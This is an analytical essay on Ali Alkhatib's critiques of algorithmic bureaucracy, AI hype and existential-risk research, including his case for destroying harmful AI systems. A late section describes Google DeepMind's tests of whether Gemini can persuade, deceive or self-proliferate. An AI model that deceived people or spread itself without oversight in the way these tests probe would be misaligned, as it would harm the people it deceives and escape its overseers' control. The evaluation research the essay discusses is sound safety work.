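# Ali Alkhatib's critique of AI hype and existential-risk discourse

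## Alkhatib's background and his theory of algorithmic bureaucracy

Ali Alkhatib is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people use and live with computing systems. He compares algorithmic systems to bureaucracies. He also criticises AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that exceed the evidence and help those who sell it. His criticism extends to research and public warnings about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He developed the comparison with bureaucracy first, setting it out by early 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and applied it to software that sorts videos, workers and defendants.

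Alkhatib earned degrees in anthropology and informatics at the University of California, Irvine, in 2014, with an honours thesis on the Quantified Self, a movement of people who track their own bodies and habits with data. He then worked towards a doctorate in computer science at Stanford with Michael Bernstein. At the University of San Francisco, he was a fellow and later interim director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics. He then joined the technology magazine Logic(s), where Incite, an institute at Columbia University, lists him as Data Science Fellow. In *Ali Alkhatib*, a profile in Offscreen magazine, he describes himself as "an anthropologist shouting at engineers". The joke fits his method, which is to apply theories of how institutions treat people to software, partly so that engineers cannot claim to be the only ones qualified to judge it.

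### Street-level algorithms

The first theory Alkhatib borrowed comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who in 1969 introduced the term "street-level bureaucracy" for the people in an institution who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, judges, teachers and customer service agents. Political scientists then studied mostly the elected officials who write policy, but Lipsky argued that the real power lay with the workers who carry it out. A police officer who never tickets drivers for going slightly over the speed limit has in effect raised the limit.

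In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) extended the idea to software that deals with people directly and makes decisions about them. They explained its seemingly nonsensical mistakes by the order in which events occur.

An official who meets an unusual case can notice that it is unusual, ask what the rule is for, and revise her sense of where the rule's edge lies before she decides. Her decision also shapes how she treats the next such case. A trained classifier instead applies a boundary, say between acceptable and unacceptable, that engineers fixed earlier by training it on past cases. It may assign high confidence to a case unlike anything in its training data. Correction comes only afterwards, if at all, when someone complains or engineers retrain the system. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that even a perfectly fair and transparent classifier will misjudge cases at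 the margin, so the problem does not depend on biased data.

Facebook's rule on nudity shows both orders applied to the same task. In 2008 mothers protested when the company took action against their breastfeeding photographs, and Facebook changed the rule to allow them. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated these cases as they arose. Facebook later handed nudity detection to algorithms, which keep or remove a photograph according to a boundary already set in training.

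In the YouTube example, software checks whether videos meet the company's guidelines, which rule out sexually suggestive content among other things. Videos that pass earn their makers a share of advertising revenue, while those that fail stay online without advertisements and earn nothing. The software began to label videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. When creators deleted the word "transgender" from a title and changed nothing else, the same video earned money normally. Meanwhile the software approved fraudulent cartoons in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig, and some violent cartoons reached YouTube Kids, the company's service for children.

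Alkhatib and Bernstein compare YouTube's software with a police officer who comes across a street performer. Performers often do something new, and the officer has to make sense of it on the spot. YouTube's system instead classifies hundreds of thousands of new videos a day using past data. By the time appeals or press coverage lead to retraining, it has repeated the same mistake so often that it has in effect created a policy under which creators who discuss their gender risk losing income. YouTube eventually apologised and admitted that its system sometimes got context wrong, but by then many creators had asked their audiences to pay them through outside services such as Patreon, as Lipsky would have expected, since people work around a bureaucracy they cannot trust.

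The example comes from journalists' accounts, not an experiment, and only partly fits the theory. If deleting one word restored the advertisements, the classifier had probably learned to associate "transgender" with sex. That is an old confusion preserved in the data, hardly a new kind of case. Alkhatib and Bernstein partly acknowledge this when they suggest that the training data had not caught up with how people now talk about gender. The delay better explains why the error spread and lasted than where it came from.

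Engineers often respond to such failures by adding training data. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that this cannot fully solve the problem, because culture keeps changing and some combinations of traits are very rare. A defendant at a bail hearing may resemble nobody in the records, and a hundred times as much data might add only one person like her. Crowd work, in which companies pay strangers for small online tasks, has a similar problem. Quality-control software compares each answer with the most common one, or with a single answer fixed in advance. A worker who interprets an ambiguous task in a sensible but unusual way may go unpaid, because the software cannot distinguish that answer from one given without effort.

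In the 2019 paper, Alkhatib and Bernstein propose moderate remedies: appeals to someone with no stake in the original decision, and compensation for lost income. They also suggest that YouTube show creators the videos its classifier treated as most similar to their own, so that creators can point out where the comparison fails.

Part of the argument has aged, because Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that software could not reflect on a case before deciding it. They acknowledged that matters might improve if this changed. Current language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. An operator can ask a model whether a case falls outside the written policy and, if it does, pass the case to a person. The model may still be wrong about which cases are unusual, but the sharp contrast between an official who thinks first and a machine that decides first no longer holds for every system.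 Better reasoning does not determine who may overrule the answer, which became the subject of Alkhatib's next paper.

### Abridged maps and the power to impose them

Alkhatib came to think that the 2019 paper explained why a system makes a bad decision in a hard case, but not why systems keep ending up in such cases. He took up that question in *To Live in their Utopia* (2021), drawing on the work of the anthropologists James C. Scott and David Graeber.

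Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* is a study of grand administrative schemes that failed, and its main example is scientific forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. They drew up maps and tables that recorded the timber and left out nearly everything else, including the undergrowth and the ways villagers used the woods. The omissions became harmful when foresters replanted the land to match the map, with a single crop of trees in a grid. Yields rose at first in some places, as VentureBeat recounted in a January 2021 report on Alkhatib's paper, but dropped sharply in the second generation of trees because the forest had depended on things the map omitted.

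Alkhatib sees a machine-learning model as an abridged map of this kind. The abridgement may be harmless. His own step counter once showed two weeks without a run, but he could disregard the gap because he knew he had just moved house and gone into quarantine. A model has only the data, without that context.

In his harder example, one person has $8 to their name and a neighbour has $250,000. The direct explanation may be that the first person's ancestors were slaves, but the data has a column for ZIP codes and none for slavery. A model trained on such data will account for the gap by ZIP code or some other recorded variable, and its predictions may even be accurate, because where Americans live reflects that history. A lender who relied on the model would treat the result of an injustice as an ordinary fact about the applicant.

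In a conference video that InApps quotes, Alkhatib goes further and says that no dataset "adequately conveys white supremacy, or slavery, or colonialism". That is too strong if he means that historical data cannot help, since an analyst could add the 1930s maps on which a federal agency marked Black neighbourhoods as bad credit risks. But the analyst must already know that this history matters, and the model will not provide that knowledge by itself.

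An incomplete map does little damage until institutions act on it, and Alkhatib argues that they do. He writes that systems go from "making sense of the world" to "making the world make sense", and whatever the designers left out becomes a target "of erasure". The YouTube creators who cut a word from their titles to be paid fit this description closely. The classifier had no proper category for them, so they changed how they described themselves until their videos passed.

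Drawing on Graeber's *The Utopia of Rules*, Alkhatib argues that power turns a bad map of people's lives into a bureaucracy. Games and bureaucracies both run on invented rules, but a player can stop playing. If people can leave an institution, absurd rules drive them away, which gives somebody a reason to fix the rules. If they cannot leave, nothing forces a correction, and the institution's picture of their lives can become less and less accurate. Alkhatib therefore thinks that even if engineers cleaned the data and reviewed the code perfectly, the system would still drift if the people it judges had no way to challenge it.

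The ability to leave is also unequal, so a rule applied evenly can harm some people far more than others. A president whom Twitter suspends has other ways to reach the public, while a woman who has built her career on the platform may lose her living.

In his theory of algorithmic bureaucracy, Alkhatib argues that algorithmic systems resemble administrations that force people to fit a simplified model of the world. He writes that AI systems do harm because "they exhort us to live in their utopia", the demand that the paper's title refers to. One of his remedies is refusing to take part in unjust systems. He later took this idea much further when he defined AI itself as "an ideological project" that moves authority from individuals to central powers, in a line quoted by A Working Library.

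The theory is based on an analogy with forestry, which cannot serve as evidence for it. The trees failed for biological reasons. Finding out whether a lender's or a platform's model gets worse over time because people cannot escape it would require measurements that a theoretical essay does not provide.

### The comparison with human officials

Long before anyone automated them, human bureaucracies imposed crude categories on people who could not leave, and their officials often used discretion to discriminate. Alkhatib and Bernstein concede this, citing officials whose guidelines rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as less safe to insure than white ones, and Boston police who took payoffs to go easy on organised crime. They also grant that a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm.

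Software has an advantage over a human judge, because an auditor can run it again with one detail changed. Creators found YouTube's error by changing one word and resubmitting the video, but nobody can send the same defendant back before the same judge with only her race altered. Automation may also improve outcomes. Alkhatib and Bernstein themselves cite research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that algorithmic bail recommendations could cut jailing by 40% with no change in crime.

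Alkhatib's theory can answer part of this. An audit reveals an error but does not give the person harmed any power to get it corrected. The creators knew exactly which word cost them their income and still had to wait for YouTube to act. A faulty classifier can also repeat one error for everyone on a platform, while a prejudiced official harms only the people who come to her desk.

The theory does not adequately address how officials behave on average. Alkhatib and Bernstein show that officials can rethink a rule, but they do not measure how often officials do so. Lipsky himself wrote about the routines that overworked officials adopt to manage their workload, and an official who follows a routine is not rethinking anything. If most bail hearings are hurried, a defendant might reasonably prefer a tested algorithm with a right of appeal, and neither paper shows that she would be mistaken.

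In practice she will often face both. Judges and court staff resist algorithmic recommendations by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly. In *Making the eyes of the state*, Cerna-Aragon and García (2025) found that Peruvian officials bent rules and invented workarounds to make a system function in local conditions. The paper presents this as more a balancing act with bad rules and too little money than domination from above. The critic Rob Horning, reading Scott alongside Alkhatib's paper in *The slovenly wilderness*, had already predicted that new local knowledge would develop around AI systems to make them seem to work, at the expense of those the systems treat worst.

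That discretion may be shrinking. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes US federal agencies that increasingly require officials to use software to evaluate claims and make enforcement decisions. These officials still meet the public, but the software's designers have already made part of the decision for them.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Alkhatib's two papers belong to AI ethics, where research and advocacy focus on harms that deployed systems do to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. AI safety research and advocacy focus on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of control. Some people work on both, but the two communities developed largely separately, and their disagreement became public in 2023.

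In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all prominent in AI ethics, replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

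## AI as a political project, and the case for refusing it

The ethics and safety communities argued over what to do about AI without agreeing on a definition of it. Alkhatib offered his own in *Defining AI*, a December 2024 blog post. It starts from a disagreement with two other critics of hype, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

### Two identical insurance formulas

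Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, suggest three questions for deciding whether a computer system counts as AI. Would a person need training or creative effort to do the same task? Did the system's behaviour emerge indirectly, for instance by learning from examples, or did a programmer specify it? Does the system act with some autonomy and adapt to its surroundings? They point out that, under the second question, an insurer's pricing formula might oddly count as AI if a computer worked it out from past claims, but not if an expert wrote it, even when the two formulas are identical.

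Alkhatib takes this as a reason to reject the definition. Under it, two customers could pay the same unfair premium, but only one would have a complaint about AI, and neither could easily find out which one she was. He holds that the people a system harms cannot see its inner workings and should not need an expert to tell them what to call it. The name then has to depend on what such systems do to people, and Alkhatib thinks they all have the same effect. He concludes that AI is a project to "shift authority and autonomy away from individuals, towards centralized structures of power". A Working Library likens this view to that of Ursula Franklin, the physicist who defined technology as a practice that includes how people organise their work as well as the machines they use.

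Alkhatib is partly arguing against a view that Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold. They write that none of their questions gives a complete definition, and that the label owes much to habit and marketing. But the oddity he criticizes is real, and it also appears in law. The EU's AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A health insurer could therefore face different duties for the same formula, depending on where it came from.

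Alkhatib also compares handguns, which fire bullets, with stun guns, which deliver electric shocks. A person facing either cares far more about what it will do to her than about how it works. But the comparison also gives his opponents an argument, because what a weapon does to a body depends on how it works, which is why police forces have separate rules for the two.

A long dispute in Idaho supports his point about inner workings. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines it as one of 43 conflicts over AI. The state used a formula to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. When people challenged their cuts, the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, which they could show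 without seeing the formula. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula.

They did need experts, however. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) report that the Idaho case took more than $40,000 in expert consultations and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. They also found that large technical audits were highly effective in getting organisations to give up harmful systems. One such audit, Gender Shades, measured how much less accurately commercial facial recognition worked for some races and genders, and many organisations cited it when they suspended the sale or use of the technology. So even people who can recognise an injustice on their own will often want an expert's help to end it.

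### Why Narayanan and Kapoor separate technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare using the word "AI" to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft while arguing furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment. Their main example is policing, where civil rights advocates often group facial recognition with software that predicts who will commit a crime.

Facial recognition and tools that predict reoffending fail for different reasons. A clear photograph contains the information needed to identify a face, so more data and computing power have made facial recognition more accurate. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its error rate fell fifty-fold between 2014 and 2020, to 0.08%. A defendant's file does not show whether he is remorseful or whether the police arrested the wrong man, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more computing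 power will ever provide that information. Most people whom these tools label high risk do not commit another crime.

What critics should demand depends on whether the technology works. Software that cannot do its job should not decide who stays in jail, but facial recognition is dangerous largely because it works. The company that runs Madison Square Garden, a New York concert venue, used it to turn away lawyers whose firms had sued the company, including one who had been given tickets for her birthday. A campaign that calls the technology inaccurate would miss both this abuse and the technology's benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a three-week operation in which the Department of Homeland Security used it on old child-exploitation cases and reportedly made hundreds of identifications of children and abusers.

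The concert venue fits Alkhatib's definition rather well, since the software made no mistake and the harm came entirely from who controlled it. He could also object to how Narayanan and Kapoor assign blame. When they wrote, six Americans, all Black, had been falsely arrested after facial recognition searches, and they attribute most of the failures to officers. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff based on a 2015 photograph although one from 2021 was available, and the city's police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Pi and colleagues list that explanation among the ways institutions defend a contested system, while granting that it is sometimes true. If officers tend to trust a match too much, it makes little sense to call the arrest a purely human or purely technical error.

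### Hard cases

A benefits office that works entirely on paper can move authority from the claimant to the centre just as Alkhatib describes, if clerks score each claimant against a form drawn up in the capital and nobody may argue with the score. Given his theory of algorithmic bureaucracy, Alkhatib might welcome the resemblance, but a definition of AI that covers paper bureaucracy no longer identifies what computers add. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives an account of what they add in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which argues that computing systems, especially those using AI, let fewer people affect more choices in more lives. He adds that any software centralises power as people come to rely on it, "AI or otherwise". If he is right, centralisation does not distinguish AI from other software.

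A patient might run a language model on her own computer to find errors in a bill that the hospital may have written with the same model. Her copy gives her more authority, so it hardly counts as AI under Alkhatib's definition, but the hospital's copy does. He could reply that he is defining a project, not individual programs, and that she still depends on the company that trained the model. But then people could no longer use the definition to judge for themselves whether the software in front of them is AI, which he wanted them to be able to do.

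Chess programs are a simpler case, and the definition is too narrow to include them. Researchers have treated chess as an AI problem since the 1950s, yet a hobbyist who loses to one on her phone gives up no authority to anyone.

A more cautious version in the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls AI an ideological project "as it's currently developed and deployed". This is a claim about today's industry, so evidence could refute it, but the chess program and the patient's model do not. Alkhatib's wording is harder to test, because if "AI" means whatever takes power from people, the claim is true by definition and the dispute becomes whether a given system counts as AI. In Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI Disconnected from Reality?*, he explains that he likes using algorithmic systems to organise his life and does not reject technology as such, provided people can refuse it when it does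 harm.

Counterexamples may not trouble Alkhatib much, since he judges definitions by their usefulness and invites readers to reject his. The definition is useful to some people, such as the tenants of a Brooklyn apartment complex who opposed their landlord's plan to control the entrance with facial recognition. Tenants like them can object to losing control over their front door without learning how the scanner works. The definition is less useful to legislators, because companies need to know in advance which products a law covers.

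### Compute thresholds

Some legislators have answered that question with a compute threshold, a legal rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Alkhatib objects to the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI. Like the source of the insurance formula, the number describes how engineers built a model, not how the model affects people. Much smaller systems can do serious harm. Arkansas used a simple program to allot home care to disabled people, and it substantially cut the hours of nearly half of them.

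Defenders of thresholds reply that a compute threshold is only an easy first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, whereas testing every model for dangerous abilities would take far more work and could begin only afterwards. A model that crosses the threshold gets more scrutiny to determine how dangerous it is.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate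 smaller models as posing systemic risk.

The EU law is also a better response to Alkhatib than the filter argument, because it sets separate duties for AI used in hiring, credit and public benefits, regardless of training compute. A compute threshold alone would miss nearly every system in his earlier work. It also becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time, since better training methods produce stronger models from the same number of operations. California's legislators anticipated this and told a state department to recommend updates to their law's definitions every year.

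### The argument for destruction

Alkhatib argued for getting rid of AI in *Destroy AI* (2024), a short post dated 24 June, six months before he defined AI. He writes that he is losing interest in making algorithmic systems fairer or more transparent, and wants to make the moral case for sabotaging and destroying them as a response to harm. He thinks the idea is too simple to need a full defence, so readers have to piece together the steps of the argument.

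Alkhatib argues that some systems exist to do violence. His examples are systems that separate families, bomb schools and neighbourhoods, force people from their homes or deny medical care to those who most need it. Making such a system fairer does not change its purpose. Software that chooses which homes to bomb is no more acceptable to the people inside them if it chooses without racial bias. He concludes that reform cannot be the only response, and he reverses the usual burden of proof. He says people should be prepared to destroy any system if no one can make "a compelling affirmative case" for its existence, and that the threat "must be credible".

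Alkhatib's argument is weakest where it moves from violent systems to systems in general. Anyone who thinks bombing a school is wrong can oppose software that helps do it without accepting a general rule about the burden of proof. That rule needs separate support, and his theory of algorithmic bureaucracy provides some. Institutions impose these systems on people who cannot leave, and whoever imposes something on others normally owes them a reason. This reasoning applies well to a welfare algorithm but less well to a chatbot that people choose to use, although Alkhatib would dispute how free that choice is, since he sees large companies pushing language models on everyone.

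Alkhatib's precedent is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Their name later became an insult for people who fear technology. But in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the movement, explains that they knew the machinery well. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) adds that they were concerned about the consolidation of control, which is close to Alkhatib's complaint about AI.

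The Luddites are less encouraging as a precedent for success. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the army put the movement down, and the factories stayed. In Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, Merchant says crowds cheered the Luddites in the streets, but he expected Hollywood's writers to do better because they had a union that could force employers to bargain. The writers won contractual limits on AI in 2023 by going on strike.

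*Destroy AI* is also a farewell to Alkhatib's own field, human-computer interaction, which he writes has reached a state of "abject failure". He accuses CHI, the field's main conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, of failing to respond when AI deskilled creative workers and of making room for people who invent "probabilities of doom". He thinks designers are committed to designing systems, and will ask how to fix one even when it is ruining somebody's life. He and Bernstein had asked the same question about YouTube in 2019.

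Alkhatib's verdict on FAccT is too harsh. Three weeks before his post, Johnson and colleagues presented their study at the conference on how organisations come to abandon harmful algorithms. They say academics had paid the question little attention, which partly supports his criticism. Since then, *Research as Resistance* (2025) has urged researchers in human-computer interaction to work against technology hype, for instance by using more precise terms than "AI" for products.

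Alkhatib returned to the theme in a podcast interview with Paris Marx on 26 December 2024, *Maybe We Should Destroy AI w/ Ali Alkhatib* (Tech Won't Save Us, 2024). According to the episode description, it "sometimes" makes sense for people to destroy AI systems that are harming them. This is narrower than the post's claim that every system has to be justified, but the wording is the show's and may not be his.

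### Objections to destruction

Alkhatib writes that "we" will destroy the systems that fail his test, but does not explain who belongs to that group or who hears the defence. Even people who live under these systems disagree about them. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. A majority can favour a system that harms a minority, so a vote would not protect everyone he has in mind. But saboteurs who acted alone would overrule their neighbours as well as the company. He suggests a more democratic route in the Analytics India Magazine interview, where he says society needs to stop companies from selling decisions such as airstrikes.

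A system that harms some of the people it judges may be one that others depend on. Spain's interior ministry uses software to rate the risk that a violent man will attack a woman again, which affects how much protection police give her. The software has underestimated the danger in some cases, leaving women without protection they needed. If somebody destroyed it overnight, women it had rated correctly could lose their protection too, unless the police had another method ready. Removing a system also does not restore what it replaced. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its hotline staff shortly before users showed that its chatbot gave harmful advice. The association took the chatbot down but did not bring back the hotline.

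Alkhatib's case also depends on reform achieving little, and the evidence for that is mixed. Of the 40 contested algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, organisations had abandoned 24, mostly by their own decision. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so these figures do not measure how often campaigns succeed, but they do show that people can get rid of a system without sabotage.

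People who ask a state to stop using a program may wait a long time. One person asked Arkansas to switch off its program and go back to human assessors, but this took three years and a court ruling. The state then paid three plaintiffs $460,000, while hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. Idaho had still not fully carried out the 2017 order when Pi and colleagues wrote in 2026.

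Unlike destruction, however, lawful pressure can undo past decisions. In 2020, British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had given school-leavers with their teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Such remedies are rare. Most organisations that gave up an algorithm left its old decisions in place and did not, for example, reconsider rejected job applicants.

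Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended fastest when the harm was plain and the institution had an easy alternative, such as teachers' grades. The systems Alkhatib most wants gone rarely meet those conditions. Google's employees got the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. They failed to get it to drop Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that bars Google from withdrawing its services. Pi and colleagues put the 2023 letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause in the same category as Nimbus. The letter was also well publicized, but it concerned harm that had not yet happened, and complying would have gone against the companies' commercial interests.

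## His objections to research on dangerous AI capabilities

Alkhatib recorded his most detailed criticism of research into extreme risks on 24 June 2024, the same date that appears on *Destroy AI*. The recording is Bender and Hanna's *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, hosted it without her usual co-host, Alex Hanna. Alkhatib had suggested discussing Google DeepMind's "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", and he apologised to Bender for making her read it.

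A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as deceiving people or aiding cyberattacks. The DeepMind team tried out such tests on Google's own model, Gemini 1.0. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, "self-proliferation" (whether a model can set itself up without human help) and "self-reasoning". The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported "early warning signs", and hoped to advance "a rigorous science" of such testing. It also sketched a fifth area, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which Alkhatib interpreted as a bid for defence money. No one on the podcast spoke for the study.

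### Harms without their context

Alkhatib was angriest about a sentence in which the team declined to test "highly contextualized misuse scenarios", such as a particular group spreading disinformation on social media. He said that for someone trained in anthropology, the context is everything. He compared the team to people who want to be surgeons but find bodily fluids too gross. He suggested that one harm worth studying was AI companies' use of electricity and water while heat waves kill people, and mentioned temperatures above 120°F in Delhi and more than a thousand deaths in Mecca. He did not show that any data centre had deprived those people of cooling, though he wanted that kind of local detail from DeepMind.

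Scientists often have good reason to leave context out at first. A toxicologist can measure how poisonous a chemical is before anyone knows who will come into contact with it. A regulator can use the result to decide whether to look further, even though it doesn't predict who will be hurt, and can use a capability test in the same way.

Alkhatib's own theory of algorithmic bureaucracy supplies a better argument than the surgery joke. A capability score is an abridged map that records whether a model completed a task but omits who would use the model, against whom, and what already protects the victim. This does little damage while only researchers use the score, but Alkhatib said that legislative proposals in the EU and the US were already citing the work. Bender concluded that people who will not deal with the real world should not get to influence it. Her rule would also silence the toxicologist,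 so it would be fairer to ask that somebody fill in the missing context before a legislator relies on the score.

### Charity donations and overlapping error bars

In one persuasion test, people talked to a chatbot, knowing it was one, and the researchers measured how much of a £20 bonus each person then gave to charity. Alkhatib mocked the team for treating a charitable gift as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The obvious reply is that the gift represented money a fraudster might extract, since researchers can hardly defraud their participants. He partly accepted this, saying that one extra word would have made the team's meaning clearer. The measure is still imperfect, because someone who gives £4 to a good cause after a pleasant chat might give a fraudster nothing.

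He had a stronger complaint about the team's use of sources. He said the team took the donation task from a paper on helping people write appeals for good causes and recast it as evidence of danger. Bender objected that the team cited a 2020 paper by McGuffie and Newhouse on the persuasive powers of AI. As she described it, that paper warned that extremists could fill message boards with generated text so that recruits felt less alone. Anyone can check these complaints against the cited papers. If they are right, the team overstated what earlier research had found, although its own measurements would stand.

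Alkhatib then turned to a chart of the average donation in four groups, one without a chatbot and three with different versions of Gemini. Each average had a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95 out of 100 studies. The team reported a small positive effect on donations. Alkhatib replied that the intervals overlapped, so nobody could say with statistical confidence that there was any effect, a point he called "stats 101".

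The rule he used is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose people who don't talk to a chatbot give £3.00 on average, and a separate group that talks to one gives £4.60. Each average has a standard error of £0.50, which measures how much the average would vary between samples. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
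|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | £3.00 | £0.50 | £2.02 to £3.98 |
| Chatbot | £4.60 | £0.50 | £3.62 to £5.58 |
| Difference | £1.60 | £0.71 | £0.21 to £2.99 |

The first two intervals overlap between £3.62 and £3.98, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. If the chatbot had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Looking for overlap amounts to adding the two margins of error, as if both averages were likely to be far off at once and in opposite directions. Because the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.50² + 0.50²), or about £0.71, rather than the £1.00 obtained by adding the two standard errors.

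*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn, Rothman and colleagues, 2016) lists the overlap rule as a common misinterpretation. It remains common enough that Fisher (2026) warned a journal's contributors against it in *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports that most scientists in some informal polls made the same mistake.

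None of this shows that DeepMind's own result was significant. Greenland and colleagues note that when one interval contains the other group's average, the difference falls short of significance at the 5% level. Alkhatib said the intervals overlapped "to enough of a degree", so he may have been right about this chart for the wrong reason. But he also denied that there was any positive relationship, and a result that falls short of significance does not show that the chatbots had no effect.

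### Peer review and paid forecasters

DeepMind posted the study on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without peer review. Defenders of arXiv say it opens science to outsiders, but as Alkhatib pointed out, researchers at Google know how to submit a paper to a conference. He thought they could have split the work into four or five short papers and sent them to reviewers who did not know who wrote them. He called the result a "paper shaped object". In his view, the format gave it influence that a blog post would not have had, and he noted that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, soon cited it in *Science*.

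Peer review is slow, and a company may replace a model before reviewers finish assessing a paper about it. Publishing before review also lets critics respond early, as Alkhatib and Bender did. Alkhatib himself admitted that peer review has many problems. Readers have to do more of the checking when a paper hasn't been reviewed, though the lack of review doesn't make its findings false.

In this case readers could check little of the work themselves. The team had tested versions of Gemini without the safety training that Google gives its public products, and acknowledged that outsiders could not faithfully reproduce the experiments on those products. Bender found that the prompts were on a separate web page, which Google could change at any time. These problems seem more serious than the lack of peer review, since reviewers probably would not have had the model either. Some companies have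 since given outsiders more access. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, see transcripts and interview staff about a set of security incidents. This lets METR check far more than an anonymous reviewer could, but it depends on Anthropic's consent.

The DeepMind team also hired eight professional forecasters to predict how future models would perform on its tests. Bender objected that the forecasters could not possibly know. Alkhatib said that "professional" just means someone who takes money, and offered to forecast listeners' lives for a fee. He accused the team of using speculation to validate poor results.

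He would be right if the team had offered the forecasts as evidence that models are dangerous, because a prediction about a test can't validate the test. But the team had chosen people with good records in forecasting competitions, where organisers compare predictions with what later happens. Such a record is a better qualification than being paid, and the forecasters' predictions of future scores could also be checked against the results. Success at predicting other events may not carry over to AI, though, and in June 2024 nobody could yet know how well these eight had done.

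### The people behind the study

Near the end of the episode, Alkhatib said he had looked up the authors and found that the first of them had spoken at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them prioritise risks from advanced AI. A viewer added in the chat that effective altruists had founded and funded the forecasters' organisation, the Swift Centre. Alkhatib immediately accepted this and compared the arrangement to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

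Shazeda Ahmed has studied this community more carefully. She and her co-authors began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was directing money into it. She told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that they found a close-knit group whose members were well placed to influence others. Its money also reached some computer science professors outside the group. It freed them from a semester's teaching, and they thought of it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideology behind it. Others told her they did not share all the movement's ideas but liked the community.

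Her account helps explain why researchers take up some questions and neglect others, and why few insiders challenge the basic assumptions. It is a good reason to want outside reviewers. But it does not show whether DeepMind's participants gave more money after talking to a chatbot, and effective altruists' calculations can be checked as easily as anyone else's.

Critics of AI companies have close circles too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had struggled to get past reviewers, some of whom found them too negative about the field. The contributors therefore helped review one another's work, in a process Metcalf called "supportive." Dismissing DeepMind's study because allies reviewed it would mean dismissing the special issue's papers too, so readers would do better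 to examine the arguments in both.

Bender later offered a different account of what holds the safety community together. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Bender (2025) developed a viewer's joke during the podcast that the study was "speculative fanfiction". Writers of fan fiction borrow characters and settings that their readers already know, so they can skip much of the explanation. She argues that the DeepMind study and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, likewise make sense only to readers who accept a world imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other "TESCREAL-ists". TESCREAL is Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for a group of ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of general AI. It includes effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority.

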